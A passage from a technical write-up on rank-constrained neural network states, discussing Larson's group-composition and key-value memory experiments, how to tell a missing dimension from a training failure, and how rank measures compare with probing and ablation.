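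| Squared cosine | 4 | 3 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

The zero successes for the ordinary cosine at width 4 are an experimental result, unlike Larson's zeros, because the theorem concerns words of every length and does not by itself rule out passing a finite test. If the extra dimension made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 200 chance that all seven successes in the repeat would fall at width 5. The conclusion depends on the readout, since models with a squared cosine learned the same task at one dimension below the proved minimum width for an ordinary cosine.

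These results also suggest that four seeds can be too few. At width 5, where a solution exists, 17 of the 24 runs in the repeat failed. At that rate, all four seeds would fail about a quarter of the time, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the task needs a sixth dimension. Larson's models trained more reliably, but nobody could have known that before running them.

Extra width can also cause failures that tests on short words miss. Sarkar and colleagues trained models with rotation matrices on A4 and on the symmetries of a square, both of which need a width of 3 when reflections are not allowed. Among the runs that learned ten-element words, all 17 at width 3 were still perfect at length 1,000, compared with 7 of 18 at width 6. Larson's models at d_min+1 show no such loss, but the words in that sweep had at most eight elements.

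## Tell a missing dimension from a failed training run

A capped model can fail because no state of that rank solves the task, or because training did not find a state that does. Recovery can be close to zero in both cases. The proofs rule out an exact solution at ranks below d. Both of Larson's tasks have a known solution at rank d and above, so a failure there must come from training or a mistake in the set-up.

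The ceiling helps show how well a model with rank below d trained. In the group task with d = 4, for example, the ceiling at rank 3 is 0.866. A model that scores 0.85 has almost no room to improve, so the missing dimension explains its failure. A model that scores 0.5 has some other problem as well, so its score is weak evidence about rank.

Training a network that is too small can lead to different solutions. In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek and Bendjeddou (2023) trained small "student" networks to imitate a larger "teacher". Of the arrangements they analysed, the best has all but one of the student's units each copy one teacher unit, while the last unit averages the rest. Training sometimes reached this arrangement. At other times, every student unit copied a different teacher unit.

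### A target that needed two extra dimensions

Larson's first group sweep, with 39 of its 58 runs capped, was inconclusive because the target needed a higher rank than intended. Larson had filled the spare corner of each target with a 2×2 identity block. For S4, the target was a 5×5 matrix with a 3×3 rotation in one corner and the identity block in the other. Only the rotation depends on the word.

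All five singular values of this target equal 1, so a state of rank k can reach a cosine of at most √(k/5), which it can do by copying any k of the five directions. With a rank cap of 3, the state could copy the whole rotation and leave out the identity block, or copy the identity block and one column of the rotation. Both give a cosine of √(3/5), or about 0.775, so the loss doesn't favor the rotation.

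The second option is much easier to learn. The encoder can write the identity block without reading the word, which alone gives a cosine of 0.632, and then only has to compute one column. Larson concluded that the capped models had used two of their dimensions this way.

| Cap for S4 | Highest possible cosine | Dimensions left for the rotation | Dimensions the rotation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.632 | 0 | 3 |
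| 3 | 0.775 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.894 | 2 | 3 |

None of these caps leaves enough room for the rotation alongside the identity block. A cap of 5 would, but it has no effect on a 5×5 state. The same holds for the other groups, so no capped run tested whether d_min dimensions are enough. Someone who looked only at recovery might have concluded that networks need at least two more dimensions than the theory predicts.

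Larson based the explanation on three signs:

1. The cosines were close to √(k/d_state), where d_state is the number of rows in the state. Across the 39 capped runs, the average gap was 0.028. The only outliers were two S5 runs with caps below d_min, which Larson attributes to poor training, and the largest gap was 0.166.
2. Larson subtracted the average state over many words, which removes anything that stays the same from word to word. The rank of the remainder was close to k−2.
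3. In a later sweep, Larson deliberately put the identity block back in some runs. Models with a cap of d_min+1 failed again, and recovery returned once the cap also covered the two dimensions that the block uses.

The first sign shows that most of the models trained well on the target they were given, but not which directions they copied, because every choice of k directions has the same ceiling. The second sign shows which directions they copied. The third is the strongest evidence because Larson changed the suspected cause and the failure came back.

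Larson fixed this by filling the spare corner with zeros. The target's rank is then exactly d_min, and a constant output gets no credit, because each group's matrices average to zero over all its elements. With this change, all five groups passed Larson's threshold at d_min. Larson also checked the settings of the 30 first-seed runs one by one against a list rebuilt from the design document.

The zero padding is also why Larson fitted a rotation as well as a scale before scoring these runs. Fitting only the scale would have left the choice of axes arbitrary.

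An experimenter can catch this kind of mistake without training anything, by calculating the highest score a state could get if it ignored the input. With identity padding, this score ranges from 0.535 for A6 to 0.707 for S3. If a constant output can score that well, a capped model may use part of its rank to produce it.

### Runs that stopped too early

The first S5 runs lasted 8,000 steps, and all of them fell short of the 0.92 needed to pass Larson's convergence check. The anchor from the first seed reached 0.876, and the models with caps of 4 and 5 reached 0.879 and 0.877. A shortage of dimensions would have hurt the capped models more than the anchor, so the nearly equal scores suggested that the problem was the training. After 20,000 steps, every S5 anchor and every model with a cap of 4 passed the check.

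S3 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its anchor reached 0.914, and the models with caps of 2 and 3 reached 0.900 and 0.903. Larson left S3 at 8,000 steps, so a longer run is the obvious next test for that group.

Training length made an even larger difference when the network had to apply its state repeatedly to move around a cycle of K stored vectors. Larson reports these results:

| Stored vectors | Training steps | Seeds that converged |
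|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20,000 | 1 of 5 |
| 8 | 40,000 | 4 of 5 |
| 12 and 16 | 40,000 | none of 5 |
| 12 | 80,000 | 3 of 3 new seeds |
| 16 | 80,000 | 2 of 3 new seeds |

The models with eight vectors had no rank cap, so a shortage of rank cannot explain why four of them failed at 20,000 steps. If only one run in five converges, three seeds will all fail about half the time. A sweep with three seeds per cap could therefore easily show a false threshold between two ranks.

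A model with a flat training curve may still learn if it is trained for longer. Models with states of size 32×32 and above seemed unable to learn in 8,000 steps, but when Larson extended training to 20,000 steps, they began to learn between steps 6,000 and 16,000. Larson recommends repeating failed configurations with 2 to 2.5 times the original number of steps before concluding that they can't be trained. Every cap and the anchor should get the same extension to keep the comparison between them fair.

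More steps don't always help. The seed with 16 vectors that failed at 80,000 steps still failed at 120,000. Some networks also reach a state that further training does not change. In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) caused this in small transformers by weakening the skip connections, which carry each token's representation past a layer unchanged. The representations of all the tokens collapsed onto nearly a single direction. Eighteen collapsed networks trained for another 4,000 steps without treatment, and none recovered its rank.

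The networks stayed collapsed because the training signal no longer reached the weights that had to change. When all tokens look alike, it makes no difference which ones a network attends to, so the weights that control attention receive almost no gradient. In 17 of the 18 networks, the gradient on these weights was below 0.000001 in every layer, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Measuring the gradient layer by layer can help distinguish a slow run from a stuck one, although it predicted recovery no better than the loss did.

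Delay made the collapse harder to reverse. In the main experiment, immediately restoring the skip connections to 30% strength recovered the rank of four out of five 24-layer networks, but waiting 500 steps to do so recovered none. If a capped model collapses for a similar reason, fixing the cause and restarting is probably better than continuing to train.

### Numerical failures and other ways to impose the cap

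Larson trained three seeds to store eight pairs with a cap of 7, and only the one described earlier converged. The other two failed because the gradient through the truncation step became unstable, so their failure is not evidence about the missing dimension.

Numerical failures are easiest to overlook at caps below d, because the experimenter expects low recovery there. Results for each seed and a count of skipped or invalid updates make these failures visible. Larson's archive for the main stored-pair sweep includes neither.

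An independent check is to build Z as a product of two thin matrices, ABᵀ, instead of truncating it. If the two methods give the same score at the same rank cap, instability in the decomposition is unlikely to explain that score.

Factorisation has difficulties of its own, which researchers have studied mainly in weight matrices. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, trained language models in which almost every weight matrix W was a product ABᵀ. A training step changes A by ΔA and B by ΔB, so the product changes by

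ΔW = ΔA Bᵀ + A ΔBᵀ + ΔA ΔBᵀ

The change in W therefore grows with the size of the factors. If A and B each have a largest singular value of 10, and their updates each have a largest singular value of 0.01, W can change by as much as 0.2, twenty times the size of either update. With AdamW, a standard optimiser, the updates to W in one layer were 10 to 30 times as large as in an ordinary model.

Janson and colleagues stabilised the training by setting all the singular values of each update to the same size and dividing the step by one plus the sum of the largest singular values of the factors A and B. A model with 454 million parameters, whose factorised matrices had a rank of a quarter of the model's width, then matched an ordinary 780-million-parameter model for the same amount of computing. The earlier instability came from the optimiser, and low rank did not prevent good performance.

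Other optimisers can have similar trouble. *A geometric framework for momentum-based optimizers for low-rank training* (Schotthöfer, Klein and Kusch, 2025) shows that methods with momentum, which carry part of each step over to the next, can have difficulty reaching even a local optimum when the weights are low-rank. *Low-rank lottery tickets* (2022) compares ordinary gradient descent on the two factors with a method that follows the curved set of low-rank matrices. At the same learning rate, the second method trained a small image classifier much faster.

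These remedies change how an optimiser updates weights, so they don't transfer directly to a capped state, whose factors are outputs of the encoder. An experimenter can still record the sizes of A and B during training and check whether one becomes much larger than the other.

### When training fails at d but succeeds at d+1

When a model fails at rank d under both kinds of cap but succeeds at d+1, the task may need another dimension, or training may have gotten stuck at rank d even though a perfect solution exists there.

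*Sharp Global Guarantees for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery in the Overparameterized Regime* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example in which gradient descent has to find an unknown 4×4 matrix of rank 1 from linear measurements. When it searched only matrices of rank 1, it failed in 11 of 100 trials because it stopped at a spurious local minimum, a point from which no small step reduces the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. When it searched matrices of rank 2 or less, it succeeded in all 100 trials. The extra dimension let it escape the local minimum, and the answer still had rank 1.

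Zhang built this example to show how badly the search can go, not how often training gets stuck in practice. The theory behind it explains when extra rank helps. Suppose the measurements distort the squared size of every relevant low-rank matrix by a factor between 1−δ and 1+δ, apart from an overall scale. If the search rank equals the true rank, δ below 1/2 guarantees that there are no traps. If the true rank is 1 and the search allows rank 4, that limit rises to 2/3. But the distortion bound must then also hold for matrices of higher rank, which can make δ larger.

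To find out whether a model is stuck, the experimenter can start it from a solution instead of from random weights:

1. Train the anchor until it solves the task.
2. Truncate its state to rank d.
3. Continue training with the cap in place.

If recovery rises and stays high, d dimensions are enough and the earlier runs failed to find the solution. Research on compressed networks suggests that the starting point can matter. *Learning Low-rank Deep Neural Networks via Singular Vector Orthogonality Regularization* (2020) produced a low-rank image classifier by training at full rank, removing small singular values and training again. The same architecture was about 2 percentage points less accurate when trained from random weights. According to *Cuttlefish* (2023), researchers commonly train at full rank for some time before factorising to avoid such losses.

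A model that starts with high recovery and then loses it has a different problem, which may lie in its training objective. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) compares trained networks with a hand-built one that perfectly handles strings of n a's followed by n b's for every n. The best trained network first failed at n = 73. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) started gradient descent from perfect hand-built networks. With every objective suitable for gradient descent, training moved the networks away from the perfect solution and performance fell, because other networks scored better on those objectives.

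Larson's cosine loss should not have this problem when the target is right, because an exact solution has a loss of zero, the lowest possible. Drift away from that solution would point to the optimiser or the truncation. But when the target includes the identity block, a rank-3 state holding the whole S4 rotation has the same loss as one holding the identity block and one column. Starting from a state that held the whole rotation could have shown that three dimensions were enough for it, even though the sweep had failed.

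If a model succeeds when it starts from a truncated solution, the rank is sufficient, but this doesn't show that training can find a solution unaided. These results should therefore stay separate from the main sweep, where every model starts from random weights.

### Enough rank but the wrong content

A state can have the right rank and still give wrong answers. If a memory returns v₂ for the first key and v₁ for the second, it has rank 2, the same as a correct memory of two independent pairs. When v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal, the cosine between the memory's output and the correct answer is zero for both keys.

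Larson's larger memories show a milder form of this. The 32×32 states reached an effective rank of 91–97% of the target, but the three seeds recovered only 41%, 63% and 65% of the pairs, below Larson's 70% threshold for success. Their scores had levelled off by 100,000 steps, so longer training was unlikely to help. Larson had preregistered that success at this size or above would challenge the paper's conclusions.

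Recovery fell further as the states grew, with one seed at each size. A 48×48 state with 12 pairs had a mean cosine of 0.720 and recovered 0.2% of the pairs. A 64×64 state with 16 pairs had a mean cosine of 0.388 and recovered none. If the values were orthonormal, a perfectly trained rank-3 state could have reached a mean cosine of √(3/16), or 0.433, on the 16 pairs.

The encoder may be the cause, because Larson kept its width at 64 while the keys and values grew. At the largest size, a key and its value together contain 128 numbers. If the encoder compresses each pair into a vector of 64 numbers, it must lose information before it writes the state. Repeating the runs with a wider encoder would test this.

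Hofmann and Mäder's experiments show the same gap between rank and performance in language models. After the skip connections were restored, 42 networks regained their rank, but all of them still had a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats higher than healthy networks at the same step. Some of this difference may be due to the training time they lost while collapsed.

### Matching symptoms to causes

The cheapest checks compare existing scores with the ceiling and with the anchor, and they should come before any new training.

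| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a cap below d scores just under the ceiling for its rank | A missing dimension | Check that a cap of d takes the score above that ceiling |
| A model with a cap below d scores far under its ceiling | Poor training, in addition to the missing dimension | Train for longer and look for invalid updates |
| Scores follow √(k/m), with m larger than d | A target of rank m, perhaps with a constant part | Calculate the target's rank and subtract the average state |
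| The anchor and the models at d and d+1 fall short by similar amounts | Too few training steps, or a weak encoder | Train every model 2 to 2.5 times as long, then try a wider encoder |
| Seeds at the same cap give very different scores | Numerical instability, or slow and unreliable training | Count invalid updates and impose the cap by factorisation |
| Training fails at d but succeeds at d+1 | A local minimum at the exact rank, or a mistake in d | Run more seeds and start from a truncated solution |
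| Effective rank is close to d but recovery is low | Wrong content in the state | Compare each output with its target and try a wider encoder |

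## Examine the structure inside the trained state

A model trained without a rank cap can use every direction in its state, so its final rank depends on what training does with the directions it doesn't need. Larson measured this for stored pairs with a 16×16 state. The loss did not reward low rank, yet effective rank rose steadily with the number of pairs, from 2.42 for one pair to 8.20 for eight and 15.09 for sixteen.

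Low rank was not necessary for a good score. The readout multiplies Z by the stored keys, so the loss depends only on what Z does to the K directions those keys span. With eight pairs, Z could do anything to the other eight directions without changing the loss, but after training its effect on them was mostly weak.

Before training, Larson set a band of 0.7K to 1.3K for the effective rank. The results were inside the band for four or more pairs and above it for three or fewer. A small residue in the spare directions could explain this. If one singular value is 1 and the other fifteen are 0.013, the effective rank is 2.43, because the fifteen small shares add up. A residue of that size would produce the same pattern across the numbers of pairs. The list of singular values would show whether there was such a residue.

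### Group states follow the rank of their target

An effective rank close to d_min is less surprising in the group task, because a state that matches the target perfectly has the same rank as the target.

Larson trained uncapped models on zero-padded targets of rank d_min and identity-padded targets of rank d_min + 2. The table gives averages over three to five models per group. The last two columns describe only part of the state, as explained below.

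| Group | d_min | Rows in state | Effective rank, zero padding | Effective rank, identity padding | Restricted effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 2 | 4 | 1.82 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.45 |
| S4 | 3 | 5 | 2.82 | 4.84 | 2.85 | 2.16 |
| A5 | 3 | 5 | 2.83 | 4.78 | 2.83 | 2.08 |
| S5 | 4 | 6 | 3.77 | 5.51 | 3.59 | 2.36 |
| A6 | 5 | 7 | 4.67 | 6.72 | 4.74 | 3.34 |

With zero padding, the effective rank is slightly below d_min in every group. With identity padding, it is 1.7 to 2.0 higher for the same groups. So these states have a rank near d_min because Larson chose targets of that rank. They are not evidence that a network free to track the group in its own way would also use d_min dimensions.

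The zero-padded results show that training left little in the spare dimensions, even though the cosine loss barely penalises a small residue there. For example, a state with three singular values of 1 and two of 0.1 has a cosine of 0.997 with a rank-3 target, but an effective rank of 3.7. The average effective ranks for S4 and A5 were 2.82 and 2.83, which suggests that training removed most of this residue.

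### What the rank estimators can miss

With identity padding, the constant block hides the part of the state that depends on the word. Larson separates the two as follows:

1. Compute the states for many new words and subtract their average, which removes the identity block.
2. Find the d_min directions in which the remainder varies most.
3. Restrict each state to those directions and compute the effective rank of the resulting d_min×d_min matrix.

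Subtracting the average is essential because the targets are orthogonal matrices, which stretch every direction equally. Without this step, no direction stands out. On a synthetic model with no errors, the procedure scored 0.705 without the subtraction and 0.9996 with it.

The restricted effective rank can never exceed d_min, because it is computed from a d_min×d_min matrix. If a model used five word-dependent directions for S4, the procedure would keep three of them and give a value of at most 3. All 19 models fell inside Larson's preset band of 0.7 to 1.3 times d_min, but none could have exceeded the upper limit. The result shows that the models used most of the d_min directions, but they may also have used others.

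Larson also reports a rank correlation of 0.975 between the restricted effective rank and d_min. This is the highest value possible in this design because S4 and A5 have the same d_min. But with only five groups, a correlation of 0.8 or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so Larson treats the correlation only as supporting evidence.

Stable rank is much lower, between 0.59 and 0.73 times d_min. For S5, where d_min is 4, it is 2.36. Larson attributes the gap to one weak direction in an otherwise fairly even set of singular values. For example, singular values of 1, 1 and 0.4 give an effective rank of 2.80 and a stable rank of 2.16, both close to the averages for S4. The two measures put the groups in nearly the same order, so the upward trend with d_min appears with either one, but only effective rank is close to d_min itself.

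### Comparing S4 with A5

S4 and A5 have the same d_min, but only S4 is solvable, which means we can reduce it in stages by removing a commutative group each time. S4 is the group of rotations of a cube, and the half-turns about the cube's three main axes, together with the identity, commute with each other. If we treat rotations that differ only by one of these as the same, S4 reduces to S3, the symmetry group of a triangle. Removing the triangle's three rotations in the same way leaves two elements, which also commute. A5 has no set of elements that could start such a reduction.

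If this difference affected how many dimensions training uses, the two groups' states should differ in rank. Larson trained five models on each group, with identity padding, and found average restricted effective ranks of 2.852 for S4 and 2.832 for A5, a difference of 0.019 before rounding.

An ordinary significance test can't establish that two averages are practically the same, because a small or noisy sample can also produce a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend two one-sided tests instead. The experimenter sets a margin within which a difference is too small to matter. One test checks whether the data rule out a difference beyond that margin in one direction, and the other test checks the opposite direction. If the data rule out both, the averages are equivalent within that margin.

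Larson set the margin at 0.5 before training, half the gap between one whole number of dimensions and the next. The version of the test in Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, allows the two groups to have different variances. It divides the distance from the observed difference to each edge of the margin by the standard error:

standard error = √(0.054²/5 + 0.062²/5) ≈ 0.037

(0.5 − 0.019)/0.037 ≈ 13 and (0.5 + 0.019)/0.037 ≈ 14

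The numbers 0.054 and 0.062 are the standard deviations across models. Both results are far above the critical value of 1.865, so S4 and A5 pass. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for the difference, roughly −0.05 to 0.09, lies well inside the margin.

The test supports the conclusion that, for models trained in this way, the average restricted effective ranks for S4 and A5 differ by less than 0.5. It can't show that the difference is zero, and it doesn't cover other pairs of solvable and non-solvable groups. Five models per group were enough because the margin is more than eight times the variation between models. Assuming the true difference is zero, Lakens's approximate formula gives about 24 models per group for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.05.

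The choice of measure is a bigger weakness than the sample size. Restricted effective rank cannot exceed 3 for either group, so the test could not have detected a fourth dimension even if every A5 model had used one. Whole-state effective rank doesn't have this limit. For the zero-padded models, it averaged 2.82 for S4 and 2.83 for A5, with four models each. The same calculation gives a 90% interval for the difference of about −0.14 to 0.11, which is also inside the margin, although Larson did not plan this comparison in advance. Both targets have rank 3, so A5's more difficult products probably did not cause training to leave extra dimensions in the state.

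Larson also cites evidence from a different architecture. Siems and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks on S4 and A5. With three-dimensional keys, the networks handled longer sequences than they were trained on for both groups. The trained keys also varied in three dimensions.

### Why whole-matrix rank misleads in the composition task

The rank of an uncapped state can be far from the number of dimensions it uses for the answer, as the composition task described earlier shows. In that task, a 16×16 state Z moves eight perpendicular vectors, e₁ to e₈, round a cycle, and each vector stands for one entity. Four of the five uncapped models recovered nearly every answer, even after 21 applications of Z.

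The ideal solution needs only rank 8, but the four successful models had an effective rank of 16.0 and a stable rank between 14.6 and 15.6. Someone who looked only at these numbers would probably conclude that the task needs all 16 dimensions.

To see what the extra rank does, Larson divides the 16-dimensional space into the eight dimensions spanned by the entities and the eight perpendicular to them. In these coordinates, Z has four 8×8 blocks:

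| | Input among the entities | Input outside them |
|---|---|---|
| **Output among the entities** | A | B |
| **Output outside them** | C | D |

Every query starts as an entity, so the first application uses only A and C. If C is zero, the result stays among the entities and later applications use only A, so B and D can contain anything.

In a smaller example, a 4×4 state has to swap two entities. The matrix with rows (0, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) does this with rank 2. Replacing the last two rows with (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) raises the rank to 4 but doesn't change any answer, no matter how many times the matrix is applied.

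Larson's four successful models came close to this pattern:

| Model | Effective rank of A | Distance of A from the ideal cycle | Size of C relative to Z | Effective rank of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.000 | 0.7% | 0.44% | 8.000 |
| 2 | 7.999 | 1.9% | 1.06% | 8.000 |
| 3 | 7.999 | 1.5% | 0.87% | 8.000 |
| 4 | 7.999 | 2.4% | 1.45% | 7.999 |

The effective rank of A is weak evidence by itself, because an 8×8 block can't have a rank above 8. The distance from the ideal cycle is more informative, because a block that moved the entities in the wrong order would also have rank 8 but would be far from that cycle. The small size of C shows that little of each answer leaves the entities' subspace.

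An error that does leave the subspace grows slowly relative to the answer, which is consistent with the high recovery at depth 21. D's spectral radius, which determines how fast vectors grow under repeated multiplication, ranged from 1.02 to 2.86, and a factor of 2.86 would multiply a small error more than a billion times over 20 applications. But A can also enlarge its input, because the cosine score ignores scale. All 16 singular values of Z are nearly equal, so D can stretch vectors at most about 10% further than A does at each application.

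The stored-pair sweep also had a case with eight pairs and a 16×16 state, where the effective rank was 8.20. Both tasks require rank 8, and neither loss directly determines what Z does outside the stored directions. Training left the unstored directions weak in the stored-pair sweep, but as strong as the stored ones in the other task. The effective rank of an uncapped state can therefore double with no change in the required dimension.

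Capping the composition state at rank 8 would test whether training can succeed without D. A perfect solution exists at that rank, with the ideal cycle in A and zeros everywhere else. Larson's capped runs on this task used rank 7, which is one dimension too few.

The decomposition depends on knowing which directions matter. Larson knew the entity vectors because the program generated them, but they changed every episode, so Larson had to compute the subspace anew each time. In a network trained on ordinary data, an experimenter would have to estimate the subspace, and a poor estimate could make a clean structure look like a leak.

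### What a required dimension leaves open

A lower bound of d means that the state has at least d independent directions. It doesn't determine which directions those are or what each one represents, even when the state has exactly rank d.

In the ideal cycle, for example, all eight singular values equal 1, so any eight perpendicular directions in the entities' subspace can serve as singular vectors. Software that computes the SVD will return one such set, and each vector in it may be a mixture of all eight entities. Someone who interprets the vectors one by one could therefore be interpreting an arbitrary choice of basis.

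The whole matrix also has very different correct descriptions. One lists eight stored pairs, one for each step of the cycle. Another treats the matrix as a set of simple motions. The matrix leaves e₁ + e₂ + … + e₈ unchanged, reverses the sign of e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − … − e₈, and rotates three separate planes by 45°, 90° and 135°. Both descriptions are exact and use eight dimensions, so the rank gives no reason to prefer either.

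The rank of the state also doesn't show how the encoder produced it. Take the S3 word r, s, s, r, where r turns a triangle by 120° and s flips it. An encoder could multiply the four 2×2 matrices in order, track where each corner of the triangle goes and look up the matrix at the end, or cancel the two flips and combine the remaining turns. All three methods produce the same rank-2 matrix for a turn of 240°.

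### The dispute over how networks compute group products

Researchers have disagreed about which algorithm networks learned, even in small networks where they could examine every weight. These networks receive two elements of a group and predict their product. They have one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds one number for each input and replaces a negative total with zero (a ReLU).

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks convert elements a and b into representation matrices, multiply them in the hidden layer, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The matrices come from irreducible representations, which do not split into smaller ones. Their main S5 network used the four-dimensional representation from the earlier table and a one-dimensional one that records whether a permutation is even or odd. Removing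 the hidden layer's component for the four-dimensional product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on S5 and S6 and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional even–odd representation. They concluded that the neurons test whether the product belongs to certain sets called cosets, such as the set of all permutations that send item 1 to position 5. A neuron assigns each of the two inputs a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the two values add up to zero exactly when the product is in the set. For S5, 25 such tests identify any permutation.

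When they replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which the networks had never trained with, the average loss fell from about 0.000002 to less than a millionth of that. Their account also explains this result, which they say matrix multiplication does not predict. If zero means "in the set", the absolute value distinguishes zero from every other total, whereas a ReLU also turns negative totals into zero.

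Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. For S5, the structure is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the representation matrices permute. A neuron's response depends on where a representation matrix sends one of these vectors, so it is a combination of that matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. The response is also the same for every permutation that sends the vector to the same place, and those permutations form a coset.

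Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by using it to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 100 trained S5 networks. For 45 of them, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The bound was zero for roughly half the networks, many of which departed from the proposed structure in identifiable ways. The coset explanation alone gave a bound of zero for every network, although a crude proof can also produce a weak bound. The combined account is therefore strongly supported for some networks but incomplete for others.

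More recent work has moved from individual networks to general theory. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines whether networks learn irreducible representations for any finite group. According to Larson, it proves that two-layer networks learn components of this kind.

The rival accounts can describe the same four-dimensional representation, so counting dimensions could not have settled the dispute. The count also depends on where one measures. Chughtai and colleagues found that the input embeddings of their main S5 network had rank 17, although d_min is 4. Each of the 16 entries in a 4×4 matrix can add a separate dimension across the group's elements, and the even–odd representation adds one more.

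These networks also show that training without a prescribed target need not favor the smallest representation. Chughtai and colleagues compared the learned dimensions with d_min for S5, although Larson writes that none of this earlier work makes such a comparison. They expected the networks to use representations of at most four dimensions, the minimum needed to keep all the elements distinct. Across 50 seeds, the four-dimensional representation was among the most common, but networks often learned five-dimensional ones too.

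S5 has a second four-dimensional representation, which the networks learned much less often than the first. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of vectors that each representation's matrices rearrange. The first representation needs only five vectors, so a complete circuit for it takes 5² = 25 neurons. The second needs at least ten vectors, so its circuit takes at least 10² = 100 neurons. Across all of S5's representations, how often networks learned each one followed the size of its smallest set of vectors, not its dimension.

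## Compare the result with probing and ablation

A rank sweep answers a different question from the methods that researchers usually apply to a trained network. It is easy to confuse four questions:

1. Can someone decode the information from the state? To find out, train a probe, a small model that predicts a property from the network's internal activity.
2. Does this trained model use the information? Erase or alter it and see whether the answers change.
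3. Can this model do without some of its dimensions? Truncate the state after training.
4. Could any model of this class, trained afresh, do without them? Prove a lower bound and train under a rank cap.

Rank-constrained training, probing and ablation can give different results even for a tiny memory. Suppose a trained state is the 3×3 diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and c. The task uses only the keys (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the correct value for each is the key itself, so the model is right for any c. The encoder sets c to 2 or 3, depending on which key-value pair came first in the input.

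| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe the state | The probe reads c and recovers the order of the pairs perfectly |
| Erase the order by fixing c at 2.5 | No answer changes |
| Truncate the state to rank 2 | Truncation keeps c, the largest singular value, and only one of the 1s, so one key returns nothing |
| Train a new model with a cap of 2 | A perfect solution exists, with 1, 1 and 0 on the diagonal |
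| Prove a lower bound | Rank 1 cannot return two independent values |

The order of the pairs is decodable but unused. Truncation to rank 2 breaks the model, although the task needs only two dimensions.

Philosophers also distinguish carrying information from using it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a network's activity represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activity to misrepresent the property. Harding links representation to claims of the form "if the network hadn't represented this property, it would have failed". Such a claim could be about the trained network with the property erased, which erasure can test, or about a network that never learned the property, which requires retraining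 to test.

### Probes and their controls

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector. A linear probe predicted parts of speech from these vectors with 97.2% accuracy. But if a vector identifies its word, the probe can memorise that word's usual part of speech, and high accuracy is then weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar.

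Hewitt and Liang built a control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

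| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, with weights of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The rank limit in the third row applies to the probe's weights, not ELMo's. The result shows that ten directions in ELMo's vectors are enough to decode parts of speech almost as well, but not that ELMo itself uses those directions.

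Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. On such a task, the best a probe can do is memorise the tags of words it has seen and guess the most frequent tag for the rest.

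The choice of control depends on the probe. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies probes that consist of a single direction, the difference between two average activations. Such probes can memorise little, so the paper uses random directions as controls as well as random labels.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a way to tell whether a representation really encodes a property. But even a highly selective probe provides no evidence about whether or how the network uses the property.

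### Decodable information can go unused

A network can represent the right answer and still output a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) applied a linear probe to a language model's final layer on trials where the model had chosen the wrong candidate. The probe identified the right candidate 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

The information can even be present in the scores from which the model chooses without affecting the choice. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. The correct label Z is 0 or 1, and the model gives label 0 a score of 0 and label 1 a score of Z − 2. Label 1's score is therefore −2 or −1, which reveals the correct label, but the model always chooses label 0 because label 0's score is higher.

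Information can also affect the answer even when it is hard to decode. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten shapes in an image. The network keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch of the image, and a separate summary token that produces the answer. To test which tokens affected the answer, they used activation patching, which copies a token from the network's run on one image into its run on another.

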